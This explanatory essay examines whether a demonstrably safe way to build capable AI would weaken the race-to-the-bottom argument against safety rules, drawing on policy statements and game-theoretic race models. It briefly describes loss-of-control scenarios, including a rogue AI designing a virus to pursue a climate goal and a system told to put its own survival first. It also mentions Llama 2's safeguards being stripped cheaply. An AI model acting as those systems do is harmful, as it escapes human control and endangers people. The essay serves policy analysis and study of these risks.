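# Would a Demonstrably Safe Way to Build Capable AI Make Regulation Easier? The Race-to-the-Bottom Argument Against Safety Rules

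## The question and the ideas it rests on

Governments considering safety rules for artificial intelligence often face the objection that a country that restricts its own AI developers will fall behind countries that don't. This is the race-to-the-bottom argument. In a race to the bottom, competitors each lower their safety standards for fear of losing to the others, until all have lower standards than any of them wanted. On this argument, a government should not impose safety rules if its rivals won't, because doing so would only give them the lead.

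Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, told reporters in September 2026 that "we will lose our edge to China" with a moratorium on AI development, and that AI companies "can self-regulate", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Johnson was talking about a complete halt, which would burden developers more than almost any other rule. President Donald Trump applies the same reasoning to regulation in general, favouring minimal rules as the way to stay ahead of China, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026).

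Suppose a legislator proposes a milder bill that would require developers to give evidence, before releasing a very capable AI system, that it will not cause a catastrophe. An adviser warns her that gathering the evidence will take months, and that a Chinese developer will use those months to overtake the American ones. She is about to drop the bill when a research group publishes a safe design, meaning a method of building capable AI for which there is strong, checkable evidence that the system will not cause catastrophic harm of its own accord. These systems are as capable as any others and take no longer to build.

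The adviser's objection no longer seems to apply, since a developer that can comply at no loss has no lead to give up. But the discovery also makes the bill look unnecessary. A colleague asks why she still wants it, since developers will surely use the safe design without a law if it is as good as the alternatives.

### The developers and the states behind them

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are the US companies with the most advanced models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Leaders at all three support a slowdown for safety, provided it is coordinated. Garekar reported that Trump and his allies dismiss the leaders' worries as overblown or self-serving. So in the United States in late 2026, politicians, more than the leading firms, say that the country cannot risk slowing down.

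China is the rival they have in mind, and the reluctance there is similar. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the whole world pace the development of the most advanced AI, which he said would require China's cooperation. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes an analyst at the research group Omdia as saying that Beijing is "definitely not receptive" to a pause that US firms have shaped. In December Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Faisal's *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (2026).

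Neither government rejects safety work itself. Beijing has published an updated AI risk framework, and Gao thinks regulation should aim to make AI systems trustworthy without holding the technology back. A rule that developers could meet without slowing down might answer Gao's objection, but it would answer only half of Johnson's, because Johnson also thinks companies can regulate themselves.

### Loss of control and misuse

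AI could cause a catastrophe in two different ways. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' and users' intentions in ways people cannot stop. Misuse means that people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, and the system does what they tell it.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has long distinguished loss of control from misuse. Bengio (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that rogue AI systems were one danger and bad actors equipped with AI another. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, he imagined people asking a very capable system to fix climate change without specifying clearly enough what counts as harm. Because humans are the main obstacle to the goal, the system designs a virus that kills much of humanity. This is loss of control because the people who made the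 request did not intend that result. If a terrorist asked for the same virus and got it, that would be misuse, because the system would have done exactly what its user wanted.

A safe design, in the sense used here, addresses only the first danger. An obedient and reliable system may even suit a terrorist better than an erratic one. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, pointed out that those refusals may offer little protection once a model is public. He cited Meta's Llama 2, whose safeguards were removed for a few hundred dollars.

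The two can overlap. In the same statement, the simplest route to loss of control that Bengio describes is a person intentionally instructing a powerful system to put its own survival first. The person intends harm, or at least accepts it, and the result is still a machine that nobody can stop. Having a safe design available would not help, because this person would not use it.

### Why a developer's own caution may fall short

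No developer wants a catastrophe. Why, then, would anyone need to force developers to be careful?

One reason is what economists call an externality, a harm that falls on people outside the decision. A factory that pollutes, for example, keeps the profit while its neighbours breathe the smoke. An AI developer that releases a system a few months early, with a small chance of disaster, is in a similar position. It keeps all the revenue from those months, while nearly all of the possible harm would fall on people who had no say. A large enough disaster would also kill the developer's own staff and ruin its shareholders, so the harm is not wholly external. But a firm that counts only its own losses will still take risks that are far too large for everyone else. The same is true of a state that risks other countries' safety as well as its own.

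The other reason is competition, which game theorists illustrate with the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each a lighter sentence for informing on the other. Whatever one suspect does, the other gets a lighter sentence by informing. So both inform, and both serve longer than if both had kept quiet.

Two competing AI developers may both prefer that they each test their systems thoroughly than that neither does. But a developer that tests while its rival doesn't will lose the market to that rival, so each has a reason to skip the tests whatever the other does. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (June 2023), Bengio gave two examples of this kind of dilemma, companies trading safety for performance and states engaging in arms races, and attributed both to the lack of a mechanism for coordination.

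A law can be such a mechanism, because if it binds both developers, neither loses by obeying. But a national law binds only one of them when the other is abroad, and the race-to-the-bottom argument depends entirely on this limit.

Externalities and prisoner's dilemmas often occur together, but they are separate problems. A developer with no rivals would still put outsiders at risk, and two rivals could drive each other into carelessness even if all the harm fell on themselves. Both problems depend on the safety cost, meaning whatever a developer gives up in speed, money or performance by building safely. Without it, developers would gain little by skipping precautions.

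### The main kinds of safety rule

"Regulation" covers measures that demand very different things. Testing rules require the developer or an outside body to check a system for dangerous abilities and behaviour, usually before release. Disclosure rules require the developer to report what it is building and the results of its tests. Licensing rules require permission to build or release certain systems. Bengio's FAQ recommended evaluation, reporting, licensing and auditing in reply to the complaint that nobody can regulate a technology that does not exist yet. He argued that these measures work for any dangerous technology, whatever form it takes.

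Liability, by contrast, leaves the developer free to act but makes it pay for any harm afterwards, which in principle corrects the externality. But no firm can pay out more than it owns, and a catastrophe could cost far more than that. Penalties can also be too small to deter companies. Bengio's post on rogue AIs gives the example of companies that pollute and pay the fine because the profit is larger.

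A ban forbids a type of system outright, and a moratorium does so temporarily. A ban may also be conditional. In his May 2023 post *AI Scientists*, Bengio suggested banning powerful AI systems that act autonomously in the world "unless proven safe", which is in effect a licensing rule with a very strict standard.

Real proposals mix these kinds. In September 2026 three US senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill for the most capable models. It would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill might let the commerce secretary ask for proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company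 could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled who would run the safety tests, Stan reported; Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

The burden of proof matters a good deal here. If officials may block a model only after finding something wrong with it, a model can be released when nobody knows whether it is safe. In his written statement to the Senate, Bengio asked instead that a potentially dangerous system be considered unsafe until its developer shows otherwise, as with a new drug.

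The race-to-the-bottom argument is stronger against some of these measures than others. A disclosure rule takes up some staff time, but probably wouldn't lose a country its lead. A long licensing procedure could delay developers by months. A country that observes a moratorium alone falls behind by everything its rivals achieve in the meantime, so Johnson had chosen the measure most vulnerable to the argument.

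### Where the question comes from

Bengio described both halves of the legislator's problem in a May 2023 post. He set out the idea that AI could be immensely useful without acting in the world at all. He has since developed this idea under the name Scientist AI, which Fortune (2026) described as a system for understanding the world and not for acting in it. In the same post, he warned that guidelines for safe AI would not stop ill-intentioned or unwitting people from building something else, especially where it promised a military or commercial advantage.

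In the FAQ, which followed in June, an imagined sceptic objects that limiting access to superhuman AI (AI that outperforms people on a vast array of tasks) would restrict freedom and leave fewer good systems to fight the bad ones. Bengio answers that access needs to be limited only for superhuman systems that are "not demonstrably safe", and that the safe ones could help with defence.

In his next answer he wrote that a recipe for safe AI is "not sufficient" if someone can ignore it. Part of his reason was technical. He was fairly confident that researchers could build a superhuman system that only answers questions and has no goals. But a programmer could then wrap it in software that keeps asking it how to reach some goal and acts on the replies. A program called Auto-GPT had already done this with ChatGPT.

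The FAQ also contains a small calculation that makes the connection between the two answers clearer. Bengio asked his readers to estimate four probabilities, on the assumption that society and its laws do not change much:

- *P*<sub>A</sub>, that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford;
- *P*<sub>B</sub>, that someone will then deliberately instruct such a system to do something catastrophic;
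- *P*<sub>C</sub>, that someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, that is, with goals that conflict with what people want;
- *P*<sub>D</sub>, that existing defences will nevertheless prevent the catastrophe.

He approximated the overall risk as

*P*<sub>A</sub> × (1 − (1 − *P*<sub>B</sub>) × (1 − *P*<sub>C</sub>)) × (1 − *P*<sub>D</sub>).

The middle factor is the chance that at least one of the two bad instructions occurs, assuming they are independent. If *P*<sub>B</sub> and *P*<sub>C</sub> were each 10%, for illustration, the factor would be 19%. If everybody used a safe design, *P*<sub>C</sub> would fall to zero and the factor to 10%, which is a large improvement but leaves the whole risk of deliberate harm. Safe systems might lower the total further by strengthening the defences in *P*<sub>D</sub>. But *P*<sub>C</sub> is the probability that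 anyone on Earth sets up a dangerous system, so it may hardly fall if even one capable group doesn't use the safe design.

Three years later, Bengio based a political prediction on the first half. In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he said that if researchers can demonstrate AI that is competitive, capable and safe, it will be "easier for government" to demand that developers show their systems to be safe. He said governments now focus on economic competition, which keeps them from seeing the risks.

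### Three separate claims

Bengio's position combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Competition discourages safety rules. Governments avoid them or water them down for fear that rivals will overtake.
2. A safe design would weaken that pressure.
3. Rules would be needed even then, because of non-adopters: firms, states or groups that could use the safe design and choose not to.

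Someone may accept any one of these claims and reject the others. An official could be convinced that fear of China is what holds Congress back, yet doubt that a safe design would calm it, because the two countries would still be competing for power. The same official might see no need for rules, believing that no company wants to lose control of its own product. An economist who finds little sign that competition has weakened safety law so far could still agree that a safe design would relieve whatever pressure there is, and expect every developer to adopt it without being required to. Others think legislators fail to act for reasons unrelated to any race, such as lobbying or disbelief in the danger. They would find the first two claims irrelevant, but may well still want a law against reckless developers.

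The third claim is perhaps the least obvious, since it assumes that somebody would turn down a safe method that works. A sceptic in the FAQ says that people who realise a system is unsafe won't build it. Bengio replies that people can be greedy, malicious or badly mistaken, and gives the example of the first atomic bomb test in 1945, which went ahead despite uncertainty about whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The example is good evidence that able people will take an enormous risk when they think they are in a race. But it supports him only in part, because the physicists had no safer bomb to choose, whereas AI developers would have a safe design available. How many developers would still refuse the safe design depends heavily on how close it comes to matching the unsafe one.

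## The race-to-the-bottom argument, premise by premise

Politicians usually give the race-to-the-bottom argument in a sentence. Written out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety rules slow developers down.
2. Falling behind a rival is very costly.
3. Rivals will not adopt matching rules.
4. One government cannot bind the others.
5. So a government that regulates alone loses more than it gains.

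Premises 3 and 4 look alike, but the argument needs both. It fails if China would adopt similar rules for its own reasons or if Washington could compel it to.

The conclusion also needs a comparison of sizes, which none of the premises supplies. Suppose a rule costs a country *d* months of its lead, each lost month does harm worth *c*, and the rule prevents harm worth *b*. Regulating alone is a mistake only if

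*d* × *c* > *b*.

The premises imply that *d* and *c* are above zero, but they leave out *b*. So a politician can accept every premise and still want rules. John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, wants the United States to race China and also to regulate the most capable models like nuclear weapons and airplanes (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*). He is consistent if he thinks the rules would cause little delay or prevent a great deal of harm.

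Multiplying *d* by *c* is a simplification, because the effect of losing a month depends on the size of a country's lead. A country that is two weeks ahead would fall behind, while the loss might make little difference to one that is eighteen months ahead.

### Prediction and advice

Some people use the argument to predict that governments will not regulate alone, and others use it to advise them not to. Refuting a premise defeats the advice, but the prediction may hold until officials change their minds, because it depends on what they believe. An official who wrongly thinks that a testing rule would cause a year's delay will vote against it just as firmly as one with good evidence.

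Bengio makes the prediction but rejects the advice. To have the political effect he expects, a safe design would therefore have to work and also convince officials.

### Firms and states

A national law can stop firms in the same country from racing to the bottom, because it binds them all. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (excerpted on Glenn Lockwood's website) that commercial competition will make it increasingly hard for companies to focus on the risk of AI acting on its own, and he saw legislation as the only solution.

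Many people in the industry seem to agree. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). They would have had less reason to ask if they thought each lab could slow down on its own.

Competition between countries is harder to settle because Congress can set conditions for Chinese systems sold in America, but not for what a Chinese company trains in China. US labs and policymakers therefore fear that a slowdown by America alone would hand the lead to China, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Phillips' *Will regulating AI let China get ahead* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the labs would need the government's help for "international coordination". So a company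 that objects to a rule because an American competitor would overtake it is giving a reason to apply the rule to both companies, rather than making the race-to-the-bottom argument.

### The case as its supporters make it

The argument is older than the current worry about AI catastrophes. *Regulate or Compete?* (2023) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told a congressional hearing on privacy that American companies needed room to innovate in facial recognition or would fall behind Chinese ones. In 2021 a trade group whose members included Google and Amazon warned that antitrust bills would undermine American leadership in technology. These companies stood to gain from the argument, which is a good reason to check it but doesn't make it false.

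In September 2026 President Trump put it as "whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes more specific versions from two members of his administration. Vice President JD Vance feared that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth's version is more careful because he admits that AI systems may not do what people want and still judges delay to be worse. In the terms used above, he is claiming that *d* × *c* is larger than *b*.

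The best reason for thinking so is that AI could increase military power by improving weapons, intelligence and cyberattacks. It could also speed up AI research itself (recursive self-improvement), turning a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close. A government with such a lead could dictate terms to every other country. If that government were the Chinese Communist Party, its citizens could not vote it out, and no army could defeat it. Someone who takes this possibility seriously will not want to risk even a short delay.

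Amodei once proposed a strategy along these lines. In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark (2024) quotes Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies to build powerful AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries and achieve "robust military superiority". The coalition would then share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until its rivals were better off joining than competing. Amodei now wants the whole world, including China, to slow down.

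People who mainly fear loss of control can also find the argument persuasive. If the more cautious country slows down, the less cautious one may be the first to build a very powerful system. The cautious country's rules would then have made its own laboratories safer while increasing the danger to everyone.

### What the rules cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2025) tried to quantify premise 1, that safety rules slow developers down. He looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball. These measures would require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help someone hack infrastructure or make biological weapons, and tell the government about dangerous results.

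Alexander estimated the cost of the tests from the budgets of two nonprofits that already do similar work, METR and Apollo Research, which he put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company, which would pay higher salaries. He expected training GPT-6 to cost OpenAI between $25 billion and $75 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. But people who had worked at AI labs told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1% of training costs instead. He added perhaps another 1% for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, which he expected safety advocates to ask for next.

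He then compared this cost with America's lead. The United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, which he took to be worth one to two years. If rules raise the cost of training by 2%, a developer that could have trained a model ten times the size of China's best can still train one about 9.8 times the size. If a country's lead in months grows with the logarithm of its advantage in computing power, that 2% increase would shorten the lead by three to six days. Even a 10% increase would shorten it by only two to four weeks.

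Chip exports matter far more on this measure. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips to China. As the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks opposed safety rules because of the race while also working to loosen the chip controls. This makes Sacks look inconsistent, but it doesn't show how much safety rules would slow the United States down.

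Rohit Krishnan replied in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He accepted most of Alexander's points but not the estimate, because it treats safety work as separable from everything else a company does. He wrote that about 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in its legal department, but he argued that the strain on the business is far greater. Krishnan calls this effect "coordination friction". When engineers have to wait for evaluators and lawyers, the company completes fewer rounds of trial and improvement, and young researchers who dislike compliance work may go elsewhere. He also expects rules to multiply once they exist, as they did in finance after 2008.

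Krishnan doesn't measure the slowdown at Facebook, and he grants that the company presumably keeps its lawyers because they prevent enough trouble to be worth it. Alexander means his 1% to include delay, but he bases it on informal conversations with lab employees he doesn't name. So neither has good evidence of how much safety rules slow developers down.

The dispute depends on whether a rule raises a developer's costs or delays its work. A developer can cover a 1% increase in costs by spending 1% more, but it can't recover three months of waiting for approval that way. Three months would be between an eighth and a quarter of the lead that Alexander describes. The delay doesn't have to grow with each model, because a developer can train the next one while officials examine the last. It could grow if the rule also stopped the developer from using a new model internally to help build the next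 one.

How much a rule hurts a country in the race also depends heavily on whom it covers. Alexander thinks Colorado's 2024 AI Act would do much more damage than the safety bills. It would make schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions check every year whether the system discriminates, and let people appeal against those decisions. This would burden many small users and slow the adoption of AI, and adoption is where Alexander thinks China hopes to win. Krishnan admits that most of the rules proposed so far don't seem likely to turn America into "the Brussels of AI". The two are closer on existing proposals than their titles suggest, because Krishnan worries mostly about later rules.

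In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, goes further than Alexander and argues that good rules often speed companies up. After the US Congress reformed drug approval in 1992, the median time that the Food and Drug Administration took to review a new drug eventually fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. Britain's financial regulator cut authorisation times by 40% for firms that test products under its supervision. But both figures compare a fast procedure with a slow one, rather than with no procedure at all. They show that governments can make their procedures much faster, which is a weaker claim than Abiri's. He concedes that bad rules can be expensive, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which cost American banks more than $50 billion a year.

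Rules could still help a country in the race in other ways. Alexander points out that SB 53 makes developers report how they protect their unreleased models from theft, which should hinder Chinese spies. Krishnan doubts that better security would help much, since labs already guard models worth billions of dollars and theft doesn't seem to be driving Chinese progress. Alexander also expects that a disaster would bring far harsher rules than the ones on offer now. At a Senate hearing in June 2026, members of both parties warned that the United States could lose its edge to China unless it strengthened its safeguards, according to IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026).

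### What falling behind costs

Premise 2 is that falling behind is very harmful. Whether that is true depends on how powerful AI becomes. In an earlier post, *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander pointed out that Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country now has electricity. If AI is like electricity, a country that comes second will have it soon enough. Krishnan thinks such a country would end up like Europe, which he considers bearable. He agrees that if AI becomes vastly more capable than people, losing could be permanent.

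Arbel and Tokson, also law professors, argue that the competition has no finish line. The space race ended when astronauts planted a flag on the Moon, but no comparable event would end an AI race, because the country in second place can keep going. The leading country could make its advantage permanent only by conquering the other country, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson think politicians who want this should say so openly.

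They also argue that leads in AI are short because knowledge leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The company revealed little about its methods, but rivals now knew that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which could do the same. Companies can also copy a model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese firms of doing this through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its rivals too.

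Some leads do last for decades. Arbel and Tokson cite the few countries that have stayed ahead in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. They attribute these leads to factories, capital and skills that outsiders can't easily copy. American AI also depends on scarce chips, so its lead may last longer than the speed of DeepSeek's response suggests.

Abiri makes a similar case with test results. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024, the gap on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. These figures are almost two years old, and the best models were already close to full marks on MMLU, which left little room for a gap between them. Still, the results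 cast doubt on the idea that ten times the computing power guarantees a long lead.

Abiri and Alexander both want safety rules, but for nearly opposite reasons. Alexander says America is far enough ahead to bear the burden of the rules. Abiri says leads vanish too quickly to be worth protecting. Both could be right, since Alexander is describing computing power and Abiri is describing test scores. But a supporter of the race-to-the-bottom argument can use Abiri's figures against him. If China is only just behind, delaying America by a few months is enough to put China in front. Abiri then has to show that a lead of a few months is worth little.

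In trade they probably are, because customers can easily switch models. Military advantage is harder to dismiss, because a temporary lead could decide a war that broke out while it lasted. But Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems aren't connected to networks, so even a very advanced AI might not be able to disable them. They add that a country which expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might strike first, so getting far ahead has its own dangers.

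That leaves recursive self-improvement, which Arbel and Tokson accept could create a durable lead. They doubt that the improvement would keep accelerating, because returns to research usually diminish and chips and electricity would still be scarce. A rival that reached the same stage later would also begin to improve quickly. These doubts are reasonable, but they don't rule out a runaway lead. Supporters of the argument fear that outcome so much that a modest chance of it is enough to make their case.

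An AI system that rapidly improves itself is also the kind that people are most likely to lose control of, so the assumption that makes *c* enormous makes *b* enormous too. Hegseth says that speed wins, but to defend the argument he would have to show that the danger from China grows faster than the danger from the AI.

### What rivals will do

Premise 3 is that rivals will not adopt matching rules. When DeepSeek's R1 appeared, Sacks complained that President Biden's order on AI had hobbled American companies without asking whether China would do the same, and added "Obviously not". In fact, China had had binding rules for generative AI since 2023. Abiri reports that a mandatory security assessment delayed Ernie Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, by roughly six months. This case is evidence against premise 3 but also for premise 1, since the assessment slowed Baidu down.

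China's rules also differ from the ones that American legislators have in mind. They require AI services to respect "core socialist values", which a system could do while being dangerous in other ways. China is plainly willing to hold its companies back for political control, but it is less certain that it would do so to prevent a catastrophe.

Premise 3 can also be self-fulfilling. An American official sees that China has no rule against catastrophic risks and concludes that America can't safely adopt one. A Chinese official sees that America has no such rule and reasons the same way. Both are right about the other country's current policy, but neither knows whether the other country would adopt a rule if its rival went first. Until somebody makes an offer, a country that would never accept limits behaves the same way as one that would accept them if its rival did.

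Alexander notes that people in China are also arguing over whether their country can put safety first without losing to America, and he hopes that American rules would strengthen the cautious side there. Arbel and Tokson describe the wider pattern as a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look aggressive to another, which responds in kind, and both end up less safe. Each round of investment then becomes evidence that the race is real. China's present behaviour is therefore weak evidence that it would not follow an American rule, though none of this shows that it would.

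Tegmark, an MIT physicist who also works on AI safety, gives a different reason to expect restraint. He distinguishes an arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", where both sides lose massively if either one finishes. He argues that the race to AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, is a suicide race. Developers are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it, so whichever country builds it first will lose control of it, and everyone else will suffer too.

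If this is right, the incentives are quite unlike those of the prisoner's dilemma, where a prisoner gains by informing on one who keeps quiet. A country would gain nothing by building uncontrollable AI, even if its rival held back. Tegmark therefore expects the United States and China to adopt safety standards out of self-interest, as both already do for drugs and aircraft. He would let companies go ahead at full speed with AI that people know how to control.

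Tegmark's reasoning works only if governments share his view of the danger. A leader who believes his own engineers will keep control will see an ordinary arms race with a very large prize, and will join it. Tegmark says that Amodei and other advocates of the democratic coalition accepted that smarter-than-human machines could take over, but predicted that they would not lose control themselves. A commenter on the post raised a further disagreement, over whether losing control of AI would be worse than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who thinks that the two are about equally bad and that dictatorship is more likely has a reason to race even if Tegmark is right about the technology.

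Tegmark's argument gives the United States and China a strong reason to agree to stop, but gives either country much less reason to stop alone. If China goes ahead regardless, American restraint may delay the catastrophe he describes, since Chinese companies would have fewer American advances to copy, but it won't prevent it.

### What one government can do about the others

Premise 4 is true in law, but a government can still influence its rivals. It can restrict their supply of chips, as the United States has done, or negotiate a treaty. Alexander says most advocates of a pause want a mutual one. Tegmark suggests that once the United States and China had their own standards, they could together press the rest of the world to follow.

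How far premise 4 holds depends partly on whether governments try to reach an agreement. In September 2026, Trump told the United Nations that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, had just called for binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China joined them. A government that turns down such proposals can't fairly cite the lack of an agreement as a fact beyond its control. Later that month, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). These steps are modest, and neither limits what anyone may build.

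### Which premises carry the weight

Premises 3 and 4 are true enough for the argument to proceed. No treaty binds China today, and a legislator can't count on China to copy her bill. But these premises establish only that a country that regulates alone will bear the burden alone. The size of that burden depends on premises 1 and 2, and if one of those is weak, the other can fail too.

Because *d* is so small for a disclosure rule, the argument works against one only if a few days could decide the future of the world. The argument is strong against a moratorium that only one country observes, unless Tegmark is right that the race has no winner. Politicians who use it against every kind of rule are relying on its strength against such a moratorium.

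A safe design would weaken premise 1. If developers could build safely without losing time, and could prove it to officials quickly, *d* would fall almost to zero. Then *d* × *c* would be small however much a lost month mattered and whatever China did. The other premises would remain, and premise 2 could become stronger, because a race to build AI that its makers can control has a winner. A safe design would therefore remove Tegmark's reason for both countries to hold back.

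## What game models and experiments show about racing

Comparing *d* × *c* with *b* treats a rival's behaviour as fixed, but in a race each side decides how careful to be by guessing what the other will do. Game theorists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both suspects to inform. Models of AI races are more complicated, and their results differ on whether greater danger slows a race and whether rivals should know more about each other.

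### How much safety a team gives up

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined *n* teams competing to build the first true AI. Chance gives each team a capability *x* between 0 and μ. The team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is

*x* − *s*,

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

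A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Someone who fears, as Vance does, that losing to China would mean enslavement has an *e* close to 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team had a chance of 1/*n* of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

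*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

and if this comes to more than 1, teams take every precaution. So more teams and more enmity both make the race more dangerous. A large μ makes it safer, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks to make up for their weakness. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team takes more risk the closer its nearest rival is. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

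| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, but the other patterns have exceptions. When μ is high and teams know only their own capability, adding teams lowers the risk because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

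The result is a problem for anyone who wants developers to publish their progress, because a leader that sees a rival close behind will take fewer precautions. But it applies only to information about capability. In this model, developers can't see what precautions their rivals take and respond to them.

### When a race needs rules

Those teams choose once, but *To Regulate or Not*, a 2020 paper by The Anh Han of Teesside University and three co-authors, models a race with many rounds. In each round a team either takes precautions or skips them. A team that skips them moves *v* times as fast but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The model is evolutionary, meaning that teams copy others that are doing well rather than calculate the best strategy.

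The simplest case is a race for a prize so large and so close that little else matters. Two unsafe teams reach the prize *v* times as fast as two safe ones, but lose it with probability *p*. They would therefore do better if both were safe whenever *v* × (1 − *p*) is less than 1. If *v* is 1.5, this means whenever *p* is above 33%. But an unsafe team also takes the whole prize when it competes against a safe one, so unsafe behaviour still spreads if *p* is below 1 − 1/(3*v*), or about 78% for the same *v*.

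Rules help between 33% and 78%, because teams end up unsafe although all of them would prefer to be safe. Above 78%, teams become careful without any rule. Below 33%, teams do better by taking the risk, and punishing them for it leaves everyone worse off, which Han and his co-authors regard as over-regulation. In a longer race, they found conditions in which society would benefit if teams took more risks than they choose to. As a remedy, they proposed in 2022 to let teams make voluntary but binding safety pledges and to punish only the teams that break them.

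In this model, rules start to help when the chance of failure reaches one in three. That threshold is high because the calculation counts only the teams' losses. If a setback also killed bystanders, rules would start to help at a far lower probability, so the model is a poor argument against rules on catastrophic risk.

### Whether a bigger catastrophe slows the race

In Han's model, teams become careful when the danger is great enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this fails if the catastrophe would hit everyone. Two states are racing to deploy AGI. Deploying it costs *I*. With probability π the system does what its makers want and is worth *V*, of which the state that comes second gets a share *S*. Otherwise it causes a ruin that costs each state *D*. The payoffs are:

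- for the state that deploys first, (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*;
- for the other state, *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

Each state wants to go first if the upper payoff is larger than the lower one. Both contain the term (1 − π)*D*, so it cancels, and the condition becomes

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π).

The size of the catastrophe, *D*, does not affect whether a state prefers to go first. Suppose that *I* is 1, π is 0.8, *D* is 20 and the loser gets nothing. Each state then prefers to go first when *V* is above 1.25, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only when *V* is above 6.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe only widens this region. If *D* doubles, the upper limit rises to 11.25 and the lower one stays at 1.25.

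A state that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's has an even stronger reason to hurry, because it believes that going first reduces the chance of ruin. The worse the ruin would be, the stronger this reason becomes. Tan calls this the "saviour premium".

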